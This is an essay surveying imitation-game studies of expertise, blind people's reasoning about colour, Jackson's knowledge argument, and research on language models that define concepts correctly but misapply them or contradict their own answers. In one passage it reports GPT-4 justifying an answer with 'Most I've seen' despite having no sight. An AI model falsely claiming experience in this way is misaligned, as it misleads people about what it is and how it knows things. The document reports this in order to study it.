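The same researchers ran games about perfect pitch, the ability to name a musical note without hearing another for comparison. People with perfect pitch are a minority who have spent their lives among people without it, so they should find it easy to talk as though they lacked it too. Most other people know little about having perfect pitch, so they should find it harder to pretend they have it. The results followed this pattern. Success in the game therefore seems to depend on whose conversation a person has listened to rather than on how good their senses are.

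Collins himself posed as a gravitational-wave physicist after nearly a decade among them. According to Jim Giles's *Sociologist fools physics judges* (2006), nine physicists compared his answers with those of a real gravitational-wave physicist. Seven could not decide, and the other two chose Collins as the real one. Two people guessing at random would both have chosen him a quarter of the time, so their votes mean little, but strikingly, none of the nine picked out the physicist.

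The rules helped him, however. Collins and Evans acknowledge that the judges could not request mathematics or ask about anyone's personal history, and that the researchers edited the answers to remove signs of personal style. *Spot the physicist*, a Physics World review of their book *Rethinking Expertise*, objected that one mathematical problem would have exposed him. Collins and Evans had argued that physicists don't do mathematics when they talk in meetings or review grant proposals, and that many hardly need it at all. But an experimenter who works on gravitational waves told the reviewer that mathematics was central to his work.

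The ban is fair if the game is only meant to test fluency in physicists' conversation. It is harder to defend if the result is meant to show that Collins understood the physics as well as they did, because the ban excludes the kind of question he and a physicist were most likely to answer differently.

### Pretending to see

In 2007 Collins and Evans tried the imitation game with blind people, expecting that talk alone would not be enough for them to pass as sighted. The players had lost their sight in early childhood, and the judges could ask only about adult life. But the blind players did pass as sighted, and they were better at it than sighted people were at pretending to be blind.

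*A thousand words is worth a picture* (Collins and Evans, 2016) reports an exchange in which a sighted judge asked how accurately a person can see whether a tennis ball has touched the line or landed a millimetre or two outside it. The blind player answered that tennis players are often badly placed to judge, because they are not usually looking along the line, and that even a line judge could not detect a one-millimetre gap. The answer is sensible, but he could have worked it out from the size of a millimetre and the positions of the players. People born blind can reason about colours too. The question was a poor way to find out who could see, because answering it did not require knowledge that only sighted people have.

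Rodrigo Ribeiro and Francisco Lima raised a similar problem in *The value of practice* (2016). Ribeiro, a former doctoral student of Collins and Evans, had worked on the colour-blindness trials. He and Lima argued that the game tests the judges at least as much as the pretenders. Colour-blind people know, for example, that others wrongly assume they read traffic lights by the position of the lamps, so a colour-blind judge can ask about traffic lights and catch the pretender. A judge with normal vision has rarely had to think about how colour-blind people see, and may not know what to ask.

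Collins and Evans agree that the judge matters. They reply that colour-blind judges learned what other people believe by talking with them, which is itself interactional expertise, and that a pretender still needs to give plausible answers. Both points are correct, but giving a plausible answer to an easy question can take very little expertise. A pretender's success is evidence of fluency only if the judge's questions would have exposed someone who lacked it.

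### Crossing the street

Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021) removed this difference between judges in *The Modified Imitation Game* by using the same question for everyone. They asked eight blind and eight sighted people to imagine crossing a road at traffic lights and to describe what they would notice and decide. Each person did this twice, once truthfully and once while pretending to belong to the other group. The researchers then showed the 32 descriptions, one at a time, to 221 judges, who decided whether each was genuine.

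Arsal and colleagues made other changes to the original game. They had judges assess each description separately, because when a judge compares two answers, a pretender may succeed just because the genuine answer is weak. They kept speakers and judges apart, since a person who has answered questions in one round may use what she learned when she judges another. Every judge assessed all four kinds of description, whereas blind judges in the original game never had to detect blind pretenders. The earlier analysis had also treated several results from one person as independent. Arsal and colleagues say they were adapting the game to a new purpose, not correcting its faults, but treating those results as independent does seem to be a fault, because counting one person several times can make a chance result look real.

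They measured each group's success by its sensitivity, written d′:

d′ = z(share of genuine descriptions accepted) − z(share of imitations accepted)

Here z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve. Judges who guess have a d′ of 0. Judges who accept 68 per cent of genuine descriptions and 32 per cent of imitations have a d′ of about 0.94, as the blind judges did when sighted people pretended to be blind.

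| Judges | Sighted people pretending to be blind | Blind people pretending to be sighted |
|---|---|---|
| 46 blind people | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| 39 mobility specialists | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| 136 sighted people | 0.44 | 0.67 |

Every figure except 0.24 was clearly better than guessing. The blind judges were best at detecting people who pretended to be blind, and the 136 sighted judges at detecting people who pretended to be sighted, as one would expect if having a skill helps a person recognise a false account of it. But nobody did very well, and overall the judges were right about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

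The pretenders' descriptions missed practical details. One sighted pretender sensibly mentioned listening for traffic and the beeping signal. A blind speaker explained that cars going straight ahead in the nearest lane protect her from cars turning left across her path, and that the kerb helps her and her guide dog line up with the crossing. A sighted person could work out that moving cars offer this protection, but someone who had never needed it probably wouldn't think of it.

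Judges may also have used shortcuts. The blind speakers' genuine descriptions averaged 338 words and the sighted imitations 184, so a judge could have done fairly well by accepting the long ones. The blind speakers were also older, with an average age of 47, compared with 27 for the sighted speakers. Length can't explain why sighted judges detected blind pretenders, because the pretenders' descriptions were about as long as the genuine ones, at 77 and 85 words respectively.

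That result contradicts the earlier trial, in which blind people passed as sighted. It is more surprising because these judges could not ask their own questions. But the speakers had to decide for themselves what to mention, which may be harder than answering a question about tennis.

The mobility specialists had taught blind people to get around for 13 years on average. They were not significantly better than other sighted judges at detecting sighted pretenders. But their score was about halfway between those of the other sighted judges and the blind judges, so a larger study might find a real advantage. Arsal and colleagues tested the specialists only as judges, and the specialists might have been much better than the students at pretending.

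### Whether conversation is enough

Ribeiro and Lima also objected that there was not "a single example" of someone who had gained interactional expertise through language alone. Collins had visited the gravitational-wave detectors and watched people work, so he had what they call physical contiguity with the practice. Ribeiro and Lima found that trainees in industry learned more when they could see the workplace.

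Collins and Evans answer that seeing a practice may help someone learn its language faster but isn't necessary. A visitor to a detector sees little except concrete covers and steel tubes, and Collins thinks he went mainly to talk to the people. He recalls one exception, at a detector in Tokyo, where his host told him that stray light was not causing the detector's noise, because knocking the tube that carried the laser beam did not change the output. Collins later repeated this to the project manager of LIGO, who had believed the opposite and was persuaded. Collins can't remember whether he knocked the tube himself, but argues that it doesn't matter, since the manager certainly had not.

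The story shows that words can convey the result of an experiment. It is weaker evidence of how much a person could understand if words were all she ever had, because the manager was in charge of building similar machines. The blind players are better evidence because they could not have watched tennis as adults, though they had seen other things as small children.

Mads Goddiksen argued in 2014 for a broader idea of interactional expertise, which students could acquire through ordinary teaching. Collins and Evans replied that lectures can make someone fluent only in science as teachers present it. As an example of what lectures leave out, they described a 1996 paper in which the physicist Joseph Weber claimed that his early detections of gravitational waves matched bursts of gamma rays. The paper looked like any other scientific paper, and an outsider who had only read the literature would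 not have known that physicists in the field ignored it.

By this standard, the biology student doesn't have interactional expertise in echolocation. She can work out what a bat's calls should be like, but she has never spent time with people who find their way by clicking, and one of them might soon notice a gap in her account. Interactional expertise is also not simply a higher grade of understanding, because someone could learn from years of conversation which papers physicists ignore and still be worse than a good student at working out an unfamiliar problem.

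Goddiksen also complained that passing the imitation game had become part of the definition of interactional expertise. Collins and Evans deny this. Most of their results compare groups and so can't show whether a particular person has interactional expertise, and they think the game is too demanding for most people who have it.

Collins and Evans have also become less confident of the strong hypothesis. In a footnote to their 2015 paper, they wrote that it "needs modification", because some conditions people are born with affect early brain development. A person who has never seen might then be unable to learn some of what sighted people mean, however long she talked with them. This would fit the results for crossing the street, since seven of the eight blind speakers had been blind from birth and the other from the age of three. But the two trials also used different questions and methods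 of judging, so the speakers' early experience may not explain the different results. Researchers could test this by giving the street-crossing question to people who were born blind and to people who lost their sight at six or seven, and having the same judges assess both groups.

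## Reasoning about an experience one has never had

The blind players who passed as sighted in the imitation game had spent their lives among people who talk about what they see. Many philosophers think that neither such talk nor a complete scientific account of vision can convey everything about seeing. If they are right, a person could apply the scientific account correctly to every new case and still not know what seeing is like. Psychologists have asked people born blind to reason about colours, including the colours of things that don't exist, and found that they often reason much as sighted people do.

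### The blind man and the bat

The philosopher John Locke argued in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690) that simple ideas such as yellow can reach the mind only through the senses. He described a blind man who, after consulting books and friends about light and colours, boasted that he finally knew what scarlet was and said it was like the sound of a trumpet.

In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) recount two more of Locke's examples. A blind person who hears that marigolds are yellow can repeat the fact, but may think that "yellow" describes how the petals feel. He can learn the shape of a new statue from a description because he has felt shapes before, but he cannot learn its colour that way.

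On this view, a blind person could still be very good at optics. Nicholas Saunderson, who lost his sight to smallpox when he was about a year old, became professor of mathematics at Cambridge in 1711 and lectured on Newton's theory of light. Geometry describes the paths of light rays, and it can be learned without sight. Locke could have agreed that Saunderson knew where the red band of a rainbow would appear, while denying that he knew what red was.

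Thomas Nagel made a similar point about bats in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974). He held that a creature has conscious experience if there is something it is like to be that creature, and he assumed this is true of bats. He could imagine having webbed arms, catching insects in his mouth and hanging upside down in an attic. But imagining this would tell him only what it would be like for him to behave as a bat does, and he wanted to know what it is like for the bat.

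Nagel concluded only that nobody yet understands how experience could be physical, not that the mind is non-physical. He also allowed, in a footnote, that someone who knew what a blind person's echolocation was like might be able to imagine roughly what a bat's is like. If so, the people whom Norman and colleagues trained to echolocate would be better placed to imagine it than the biology student, even if they had never heard a lecture on bats.

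### Mary's black-and-white room

Frank Jackson turned this kind of example into an argument against physicalism, the view that the world is entirely physical. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* sets out his story, which he published in 1982 and defended in 1986. The story is set in a future when scientists have discovered all the physical facts, and Mary has learned them all. She has spent her life in a black-and-white room with black-and-white books and television. She knows which wavelengths a ripe tomato reflects, what they do to the eye and brain, and why people who look at one say "red". Then she leaves the room and sees a tomato.

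Jackson argued as follows:

1. Before she leaves, Mary knows every physical fact about seeing colour.
2. When she sees the tomato she learns a further fact, namely what it is like to see red.
3. So some facts about seeing colour are not physical facts.

Gertler (2005), in *The Knowledge Argument*, notes that philosophers often compare the knowledge argument with Nagel's, although Jackson carefully distinguished the two. Nagel's difficulty was that he could not adopt a bat's point of view. Jackson thought Mary's ability to imagine was irrelevant, because if physicalism were true, she would already know everything about seeing red and would not need to imagine anything.

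Daniel Dennett attacked the second step in *Consciousness Explained* (1991). Suppose Mary's captors try to trick her by showing her a bright blue banana as her first coloured object. Dennett thought she would spot the trick at once, because she already knows exactly how blue and yellow things would affect her nervous system and how she would react to each. Most people expect her to be fooled. He suspected that people who find Jackson's story convincing imagine a woman who knows a great deal about colour, which is much easier than imagining one who knows everything.

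That is a fair warning about relying on the story, but even if Mary can identify blue from her reactions once she sees the banana, it doesn't follow that she knew in her room how blue would look. Jackson later gave up the argument and accepted physicalism, though many philosophers still defend the argument.

### New abilities or a new fact

Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis agreed with Jackson that Mary gains something when she sees the tomato, but denied that she gains a fact. In *What Experience Teaches* (1988), Lewis argued that knowing what an experience is like is having the ability to remember, imagine and recognise it. In her room, Mary could not picture red or pick out a red thing by looking, and now she can. Another of Lewis's examples is the taste of Vegemite, which no lesson in chemistry or physiology will teach. On his view, this is because the lesson doesn't give people the right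 abilities, just as a lecture on balance doesn't enable anyone to ride a bicycle. In *The Know-How Response to Jackson's Knowledge Argument* (1999), Raymont points out that a physicalist can accept all this, because gaining an ability does not require any non-physical facts. He then defends Jackson.

Lewis wrote that knowing what an experience is like is not a matter of having any kind of information. Schwarz, in *What the Ability Hypothesis Is Not*, warns that Lewis was using "information" in a special sense, in which a person gains information only by ruling out some way the world might have been. Mary had already ruled out every physical possibility except the actual one, so if physicalism is true, she has nothing left to rule out when she sees the tomato.

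Defenders of the view disagree about which abilities matter. Lewis and Nemirow required all three, but Hugh Mellor thought the ability to imagine the experience was enough. Critics have looked for cases where someone has the abilities without the knowledge, or the reverse. *Knowledge argument*, an online encyclopedia article, describes Martha, who has seen burgundy and fire red but not cherry red. Once she hears that cherry red is exactly midway between them, she can imagine it, but she doesn't know what seeing it is like until she does. The ability to imagine an experience therefore can't be the same thing as the knowledge. A woman with no visual imagination or memory seems to have the knowledge without the ability. She knows what seeing red is like while she stares at a tomato, but she won't be able to picture it afterwards.

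Lewis could reply that the woman can at least recognise the colour while she is looking at it, and that Martha knows what cherry red is like in the way we know the answer to an easy sum we haven't yet done. The comparison seems strained, since most people would say that Martha can find out what cherry red is like, which implies that she doesn't yet know.

*Why the Ability Hypothesis is best forgotten* raises a deeper objection that doesn't depend on such cases. Even if the abilities and the knowledge always go together, the question remains whether Mary gained the abilities by learning a fact. A man can usually recognise his neighbour because he knows what she looks like, and Mary may be able to recognise red because she has learned what red looks like. To find out, we have to return to the original question of what happens when she sees the tomato. This objection seems right, and it is the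 main weakness in Lewis's reply. It doesn't show that Jackson was correct, since it leaves open whether there is a new fact.

In *Lewis on materialism and experience*, Stoljar considers another objection, based on Stanley and Williamson's intellectualism about know-how. If they are right, Mary could learn how to recognise red only by learning a fact. But that fact might be a physical one that she already knew in another way, as the man at the mirror knew whose trousers were burning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses the proposal that Mary gains acquaintance with the experience, rather than a fact or an ability.

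### How Mary would do in an examination

In her room, Mary has learned everything about colour vision that can be taught. If an examiner described an animal with an unfamiliar kind of eye, she could say which colours it would confuse. Jackson and Lewis would both expect her to give the same answers before and after she first sees red, so her correct answers give the examiner no evidence either way about whether she has seen it.

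Jackson and Lewis disagree about what a perfect mark would mean. Lewis thinks Mary lacks no information about colour vision, so her understanding could be complete even though she can't picture red. According to Jackson, she would still be missing a fact about the world, because that fact doesn't answer any question about physics or the brain.

An examiner could instead hand her a red card and a green card and ask which is red, but this also tests more than experience. Martine Nida-Rümelin imagined Marianna, who leaves a black-and-white room for a house decorated with arbitrary patches of colour. Marianna has now seen the colour red, but nobody has told her which patch is red, so she might choose the wrong card.

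### Gems from an imaginary island

The answers of people born blind can show how far a person can reason about colour without having seen it. They can't settle whether physicalism is true, because people born blind know far less about colour than Mary does. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) reports that Judy Kim, Brianna Aheimer and colleagues (2021) tested this kind of reasoning with 20 people born blind and 19 sighted people.

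The researchers asked blind and sighted participants to name a common colour for each of 54 objects. Only half of the blind participants said bananas were yellow, compared with nearly all the sighted ones. The researchers also asked both groups to rate, from 1 to 7, how likely two objects of the same kind were to share a colour. Some of the objects were natural, such as strawberries. Others were artefacts whose colour matters to their use, such as stop signs, or artefacts whose colour doesn't, such as books.

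Participants then imagined discovering an unknown civilisation on a remote island. Its objects included green gems called Enlies, which the islanders used for power, and yellow devices called Kanpas, which sprayed odourless chemicals in the home. For each object, participants judged how likely the next one they found was to be the same colour. The participants had never seen these objects or heard anyone else describe them.

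The table gives approximate ratings for a typical person and object, calculated from the statistical models that the researchers fitted to the answers.

| Object | Sighted people | Blind people |
|---|---|---|
| Real, natural | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| Real, colour matters to its use | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| Real, colour doesn't matter | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Invented, natural | 5.6 | 5.8 |
| Invented, colour matters to its use | 5.6 | 6.1 |
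| Invented, colour doesn't matter | 3.7 | 4.0 |

Both groups expected natural objects, and artefacts whose colour had a purpose, to share a colour with others of their kind. They were much less sure about other artefacts. For the invented objects, no difference between the groups was statistically clear, although a study of 39 people could miss a small one. For real natural objects, the sighted people's ratings rose more sharply. They may have drawn on memories of things they had seen, such as yellow lemons, which would not help them with an invented object like an Enly.

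Participants might have produced some of these results with a shortcut, such as giving natural things high ratings. To check for this, the researchers also asked how likely two people were to use an object in the same way, and both groups gave natural things low ratings and artefacts high ones. A simple rule about artefacts would not explain the results either, because both groups distinguished artefacts by whether their colour had a purpose.

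They could still have relied on a rule that natural things of one kind share a colour. Asking about an island fruit that turns from green to red as it ripens would test for this. Someone using the rule would expect any two of the fruits to match, while someone who understood why fruits have the colours they do would ask whether both were ripe.

The groups also explained colours in similar ways. About a third of each said that natural objects just are the colour they are, and a similar number described a process, such as photosynthesis making plants green. For artefacts whose colour had a purpose, about half of each group mentioned convention and a quarter mentioned visibility. For other artefacts, both groups commonly mentioned aesthetic choices, one at 64 per cent and the other at 44 per cent.

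An explanation can be sensible even when the claim it explains is false. Medical Xpress' *Blind people can't see color, but understand it the same way as sighted people* (2021) gives the example of saying that polar bears are black to absorb heat. The reasoning is good, because black surfaces absorb more of the sun's heat than white ones, but polar bears look white.

Marina Bedny, the senior researcher, told the National Eye Institute that talking to people conveys a deep understanding of colour better than it conveys arbitrary facts. She said this was the opposite of what Locke's followers would expect. It counts against the idea that blind people can learn only shallow facts about colour. But Locke's main claim was that blind people lack the idea of yellow itself, and a person could rate every island object sensibly without that idea.

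### Fairy-tale books and instruction manuals

Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), used a question with a wider range of possible answers. They asked 19 people born blind and 59 sighted people how many colours each of 60 named artefacts was likely to have. The artefacts came in 30 pairs of similar shape. In each pair, having many colours would help one object serve its purpose but would be irrelevant or distracting in the other. One pair was a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual, and another was fruit sweets and mild painkillers.

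Blind and sighted participants both estimated more colours for objects that benefited from having many, and the effect was about the same size in each group. A separate group of 20 sighted people had rated how much having many colours would help each object serve its purpose. These ratings correlated almost equally well with the sighted participants' estimates (0.84) and the blind participants' estimates (0.82).

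Hauptman and colleagues also gave the task to a text-only version of the language model GPT-4 from June 2023. The table shows how closely the estimates agreed. The middle column averages the correlations for individual participants. The last column uses group averages and covers only the difference within each pair, such as how many more colours a fairy-tale book has than a manual.

| Comparison | All 60 objects | Differences within pairs |
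|---|---|---|
| Sighted people with other sighted people | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Blind people with sighted people | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4 with sighted people | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4 with blind people | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Blind people agreed with sighted people less than sighted people agreed with one another, so seeing the objects probably helped. The participants' explanations are consistent with this. One sighted participant said that the fairy-tale books at home were colourful. A blind participant said that such books are usually for children and that colours catch a child's attention. Another answer from a blind participant was that a manual would need a single colour so that people could find it among other booklets. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often each group reasoned this way.

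The objects were also more familiar than the gems on the island. A blind person may have heard someone mention a brightly coloured picture book or a bag of mixed sweets, and remembered it. Hauptman and colleagues argue that people can't rely on remembered descriptions for every object, and that blind people work out the rest from what the maker was trying to achieve. The very close match between blind people's estimates and the ratings of usefulness supports this, but the island experiment is better evidence that people can reason this way without any remembered descriptions.

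GPT-4 also gave more colours to objects that benefited from them, but some of its estimates were strange. Its estimate for scrapbooking tape was 4.75 standard deviations above its average, whereas sighted people's estimate was slightly below theirs. Hauptman and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 and blind people learn about colourfulness in partly different ways. The correlations in the last column are imprecise because they are based on only 30 pairs. The experiment also can't show whether GPT-4 used anything like a causal account or drew on a vast amount of text. This version of GPT-4 is more than three years old, so its mistakes are weak evidence about current models.

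Asked about the instruction manual, GPT-4 began its explanation with "Most I've seen", although it had never seen anything. An observer who treated an appeal to experience as evidence of experience would have mistaken GPT-4 for a sighted person, while correctly identifying the blind participants, who reasoned about children's attention, as blind.

### Sharks with scales

Blind and sighted people differ more in their knowledge about particular animals. In their 2019 experiments, Kim and colleagues asked 20 people born blind and 20 sighted people to sort 30 animals into groups by shape, by skin texture and by colour. The two groups' sortings correlated at 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, but only 0.35 for colour. Sighted people put polar bears with sheep and swans because all three are white, while the blind participants' sortings showed no such groups.

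This is surprising if blind people learn about appearance mainly from descriptions, because colour was the easiest of the three to describe. Sighted people labelled their colour groups with a word or two and mostly used the same words, whereas their descriptions of shapes were long and varied. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. That works well for shape and texture, since birds have wings and feathers, but badly for colour, since you can't infer that a swan is white from knowing that it is a bird.

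The blind participants' mistakes support this explanation. Half of them said hippos have fur, as most land mammals do, while almost all the sighted participants said hippos have skin. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe differed most in shape, 63 per cent of blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Most sighted participants chose the parrot, presumably because it lacks the long neck and legs of the other two.

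Inference sometimes gave more accurate answers than sight. More than half of the blind participants said that sharks have scales, as other fish do, but most sighted participants said that sharks have skin. Sharks do have scales, which are too fine to see easily.

Locke's remark about the statue suggests another explanation for the difference between shape and colour. Blind people have felt round things, so they can connect the word "round" with an experience, but they can connect "white" only with other words. Kim and colleagues accept that their results don't rule this out, but they point out that blind people learn a good deal about colour. Kelli, a blind four-year-old whom Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied in the 1980s, knew that milk was white and grass was green, and that people can perceive colours only with their eyes.

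People can also know an object's colour without using that knowledge. Speed, Poort and colleagues (2025), in *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, describe an earlier experiment by Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants named the colours of fruit and vegetables accurately but didn't use colour when they sorted the same foods into groups. In *Redder reds, redder purples, but not redder blues*, Bedny and Kim asked blind and sighted people how natural it sounded to call one object "redder" than another. The two groups gave similar judgements, but sighted people's depended more on how similar the two objects' colours were.

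Speed and colleagues' own experiment found that blind and sighted people differed in their ratings for touch but not for vision. They asked 17 people who had been blind since birth or early childhood and 17 sighted people how strongly people experience each of 100 things through each sense, from 0 to 5. For vision, the blind participants averaged 4.09 and the sighted ones 4.36, a difference too small to distinguish the groups. For touch, the averages were 3.35 and 2.74. The researchers asked about people in general because they assumed that blind participants would otherwise rate everything 0 for vision. This wording allowed participants to answer from knowledge instead of their own experience.

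### Finding out who has seen a banana

Suppose someone wants to find out over the telephone whether a stranger has ever seen colours. Asking about the gems from the island would be almost useless, because blind and sighted people would probably give the same rating. Asking the colour of a banana would be more useful. If 98 per cent of sighted people and half of people born blind say "yellow", that answer is only about twice as likely to come from a sighted person as from a person born blind. Any other answer is 25 times as likely (0.5/0.02) to come from a person born blind.

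These ratios depend on who is answering and on which fact the caller asks about. Connolly's participants were much better at naming the colours of food than Kim's figure for bananas would suggest. Hauptman and colleagues note that most blind people know American school buses are yellow, so a question about buses would reveal little. A question about an object whose colour people seldom mention would separate the groups better, but it would stop working once someone read out a list of the answers, and GPT-4 could report a fact of this kind, that axolotls are pink.

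Knowing an arbitrary fact, such as the color of a banana, can be better evidence of sight than causal reasoning about color is, even though it is worse evidence of understanding. A blind person who names the wrong color may still understand why two bananas are likely to be the same color, and a sighted child who names the right one may not.

The caller would learn more by meeting the stranger and showing them some colours. Roger Shepard and Lynn Cooper (1992) asked people with colour blindness to judge how similar colours were, both from their names and by looking at them. Their judgements formed the normal colour wheel when they worked from the names, but not when they looked at the colours. A judge in the imitation game, who sees only typed answers, would have missed the difference.

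Even a test that uses real colours has to be designed so that the answers depend on how the colours look. *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness* compared the emotions that people with and without red-green colour blindness associate with colours. The two groups gave very similar answers, whether they read a colour's name or saw a patch of it. Someone who has identified a patch as red can answer from what they have learned about red, however it looks to them.

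## Language models that define a concept and misapply it

A teacher can check for faulty subtraction rules with a few well-chosen problems because she knows the mistakes children make. She knows much less about the mistakes of a language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. A model may go wrong in a way no pupil would, as GPT-4 did with its estimate for scrapbooking tape, so a question that exposes every common human mistake could still miss the model's.

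### Keystones and potemkins

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, turned this worry into a formal argument. They define an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels each input as a valid use of the concept (1) or not (0). One interpretation, f\*, is correct. The set F_h contains every interpretation people might have, including mistaken ones.

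One of their examples is the haiku, a poem of three lines with five, seven and five syllables. Suppose people misunderstand haiku in only two ways. Some think the middle line has eight syllables, and others think any three short lines will do. The last row of the table adds a mistake that no person makes.

| Interpretation | 5-7-5 poem about a frog | 5-8-5 poem about a frog | 5-7-5 poem about a lorry |
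|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Haiku | Not a haiku | Haiku |
| The middle line has eight syllables | Not a haiku | Haiku | Not a haiku |
| Any three short lines | Haiku | Haiku | Haiku |
| 5-7-5, but never about a lorry | Haiku | Not a haiku | Not a haiku |

A keystone set is a minimal set of questions that a person can answer correctly only if she has the correct interpretation. In symbols, S is a minimal set for which f\* is the only f in F_h that agrees with f\* on every item. Here the 5-8-5 poem is a keystone set by itself, because anyone with either of the two human misunderstandings would call it a haiku.

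A model that followed the rule in the last row would correctly reject the 5-8-5 poem but also reject the poem about the lorry. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the Potemkin villages, which were only facades. A model has it when its interpretation agrees with f\* on a whole keystone set but differs from it elsewhere.

They conclude that keystones are a valid test of models if models can interpret a concept only in the ways that people can. It would be enough for models to make only mistakes that people also make. The rule about lorries is as odd as Kripke's quus, but a teacher can dismiss quus only because she knows how pupils go wrong.

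Examination scores are still useful if this argument is right. A model that gets 95 per cent on a random sample of examination questions should get about 95 per cent on other questions from the same source. But it is doubtful whether we can also infer that the model can do everything else that a person with the same score could do.

### Thirty-two concepts

Mancoridis and colleagues give an example from GPT-4o, which correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB poem. When it then had to complete a poem with a word that rhymed with "out", it chose "soft". When they asked whether the two words rhyme, it correctly answered that they don't.

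To find out how common such failures are, they tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts. Twelve were literary techniques, nine came from game theory (the mathematics of strategic choice) and eleven were psychological biases. Each model defined each concept, and 94.2 per cent of the definitions were correct, or 211 out of 224. For the concepts a model had defined correctly, it then had three kinds of task:

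- classifying, such as saying whether two words are a slant rhyme
- generating an example under set conditions, such as that it must involve friendship, use dialogue and include the word "gravity"
- editing an example so that it fits the concept, or so that it no longer does

| Task | Reported failure rate | Wrong answers | Range across the seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying | 0.55 | 27.5% | 24–33% |
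| Generating | 0.40 | 40% | 23–62% |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% | 29–52% |

The first failure rate is on a different scale from the other two. Guessing at yes-or-no questions gives wrong answers half the time, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the classification error rate to make 1 mean "no better than guessing". The models were wrong 27.5 per cent of the time when classifying, which is less often than on the other tasks but still poor when guessing would give an error rate of 50 per cent.

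Performance also varied widely between subjects, which the averages don't show. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every generation task in game theory. Claude 3.5 made no mistakes when it generated or edited examples of psychological biases, but it misclassified about 31 per cent of the examples it was given.

### Whether people would do better

Mancoridis and colleagues write that GPT-4o's combination of answers about the rhyme is "irreconcilable with any answer that a human would give". But they did not test people on the application tasks. They relied on examples they had selected to show mistakes that people who understood the concept would not make.

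A LessWrong forum post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, correctly objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply. Feynman's students could recite Brewster's law but not use it, and psychologists have long studied inert knowledge in people. A definition alone is therefore a poor keystone. In another version of their paper, Mancoridis and colleagues describe a better one, in which a person defines a haiku and also gives a few examples.

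Some of the tasks were also much harder than giving a definition. In a mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium, players choose their actions at random, with probabilities that leave neither player anything to gain by changing. The models had to invent a game in which Player 1 takes Action 1 with a given probability p. The obvious approach is to adjust Player 1's payoffs, but p depends on Player 2's. Suppose that Player 2's two actions pay her a and b when Player 1 takes Action 1, and c and d when Player 1 takes Action 2. She will be willing to choose at random only if both actions pay her the same on average:

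pa + (1 − p)c = pb + (1 − p)d

If p is 0.3, payoffs of 8, 1, 2 and 5 will work, since 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 2 and 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 5 both equal 3.8. Many students who could define the equilibrium would adjust the wrong player's payoffs, so a model that fails this task may be making a common human mistake.

The LessWrong post also criticises the examples of psychological biases. They came from 40 Reddit posts by people asking whether they were overreacting, and psychologists decided by majority vote which biases each post showed. Experts can reasonably disagree about whether an anxious post shows catastrophising, which may be why Claude 3.5 did badly at classifying examples of biases but made no mistakes in generating or editing them.

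The post still accepts that the results are some evidence that models generalise badly, and guesses that people would fail less often. But it halves all three failure rates when only the one for classifying had been doubled, so it gives 20 per cent for generating and editing instead of the correct 40 per cent.

Without results from people, the averages can't show that models misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't. The rhyme is better evidence, because a person who can explain the scheme and hear that "out" and "soft" don't rhyme would be unlikely to choose "soft". But it is a single example that the researchers selected.

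### More questions and self-consistency

A model that defines a concept correctly may only be reciting. It would be more worrying if a model's success on some new cases were a poor predictor of its success on others. To test this, Mancoridis and colleagues required a model to define a concept and classify several examples correctly, then checked whether it could answer ten more questions. Requiring more correct answers in the first step improved the results only modestly.

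If a model followed a single wrong rule, extra questions should often expose it, as they do when a child subtracts by a wrong rule. Earlier correct answers are a weaker guide to later ones when the model's mistakes are scattered. For example, a model with an independent 90 per cent chance of getting each question right would get the next ten all right only 35 per cent of the time, however many it had already answered.

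The researchers also tested directly for scattered mistakes by having nine models each produce five examples and five non-examples of every concept. In a separate query, they showed each model what it had written and asked whether each item was an example. The models' answers contradicted their original labels 11 per cent of the time on average. The rate was 32 per cent for GPT-4o and less than 2 per cent for o3-mini. This test needs no outside experts to label the examples, so it avoids the problem with the Reddit posts.

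Inconsistent answers also raise a difficulty for the formal framework, in which an interpretation is a function and so always gives the same result for the same poem. A model that writes a poem as a haiku and then classifies it as something else doesn't seem to have any single interpretation, right or wrong.

Mancoridis and colleagues also had models write new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answer them, and grade the answers. In one exchange, Claude correctly answered that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, but then did not grade that answer as correct. Across all the models, 31 per cent of the grades differed from what the researchers expected.

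The researchers call this a lower bound on misunderstanding because it misses any wrong answer that a model marks as right. But they also asked models to add a subtle error to correct answers. If a model failed to add one and then rightly marked the answer correct, that counted as misunderstanding too. The bound therefore relies on the assumption that every such slip is a failure to understand. o3-mini rarely disagreed with itself about examples, but it did so 33 per cent of the time in this test.

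### Newer models

The models in these experiments date from 2024 and early 2025. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested the self-consistency of ten models, most of them newer, on 491 concepts drawn from general and professional test questions. In two of their tests, which closely resemble the earlier one, a model gives a valid or invalid example of a concept and then judges it. The table converts their scores into roughly how often a model contradicted itself.

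| Model | Valid examples | Invalid examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2% | 5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2% | 15% |
| GPT-5.2 | 7% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5% | 13% |
| Mistral Large | 18% | 72% |
| All ten models | 6% | 17% |

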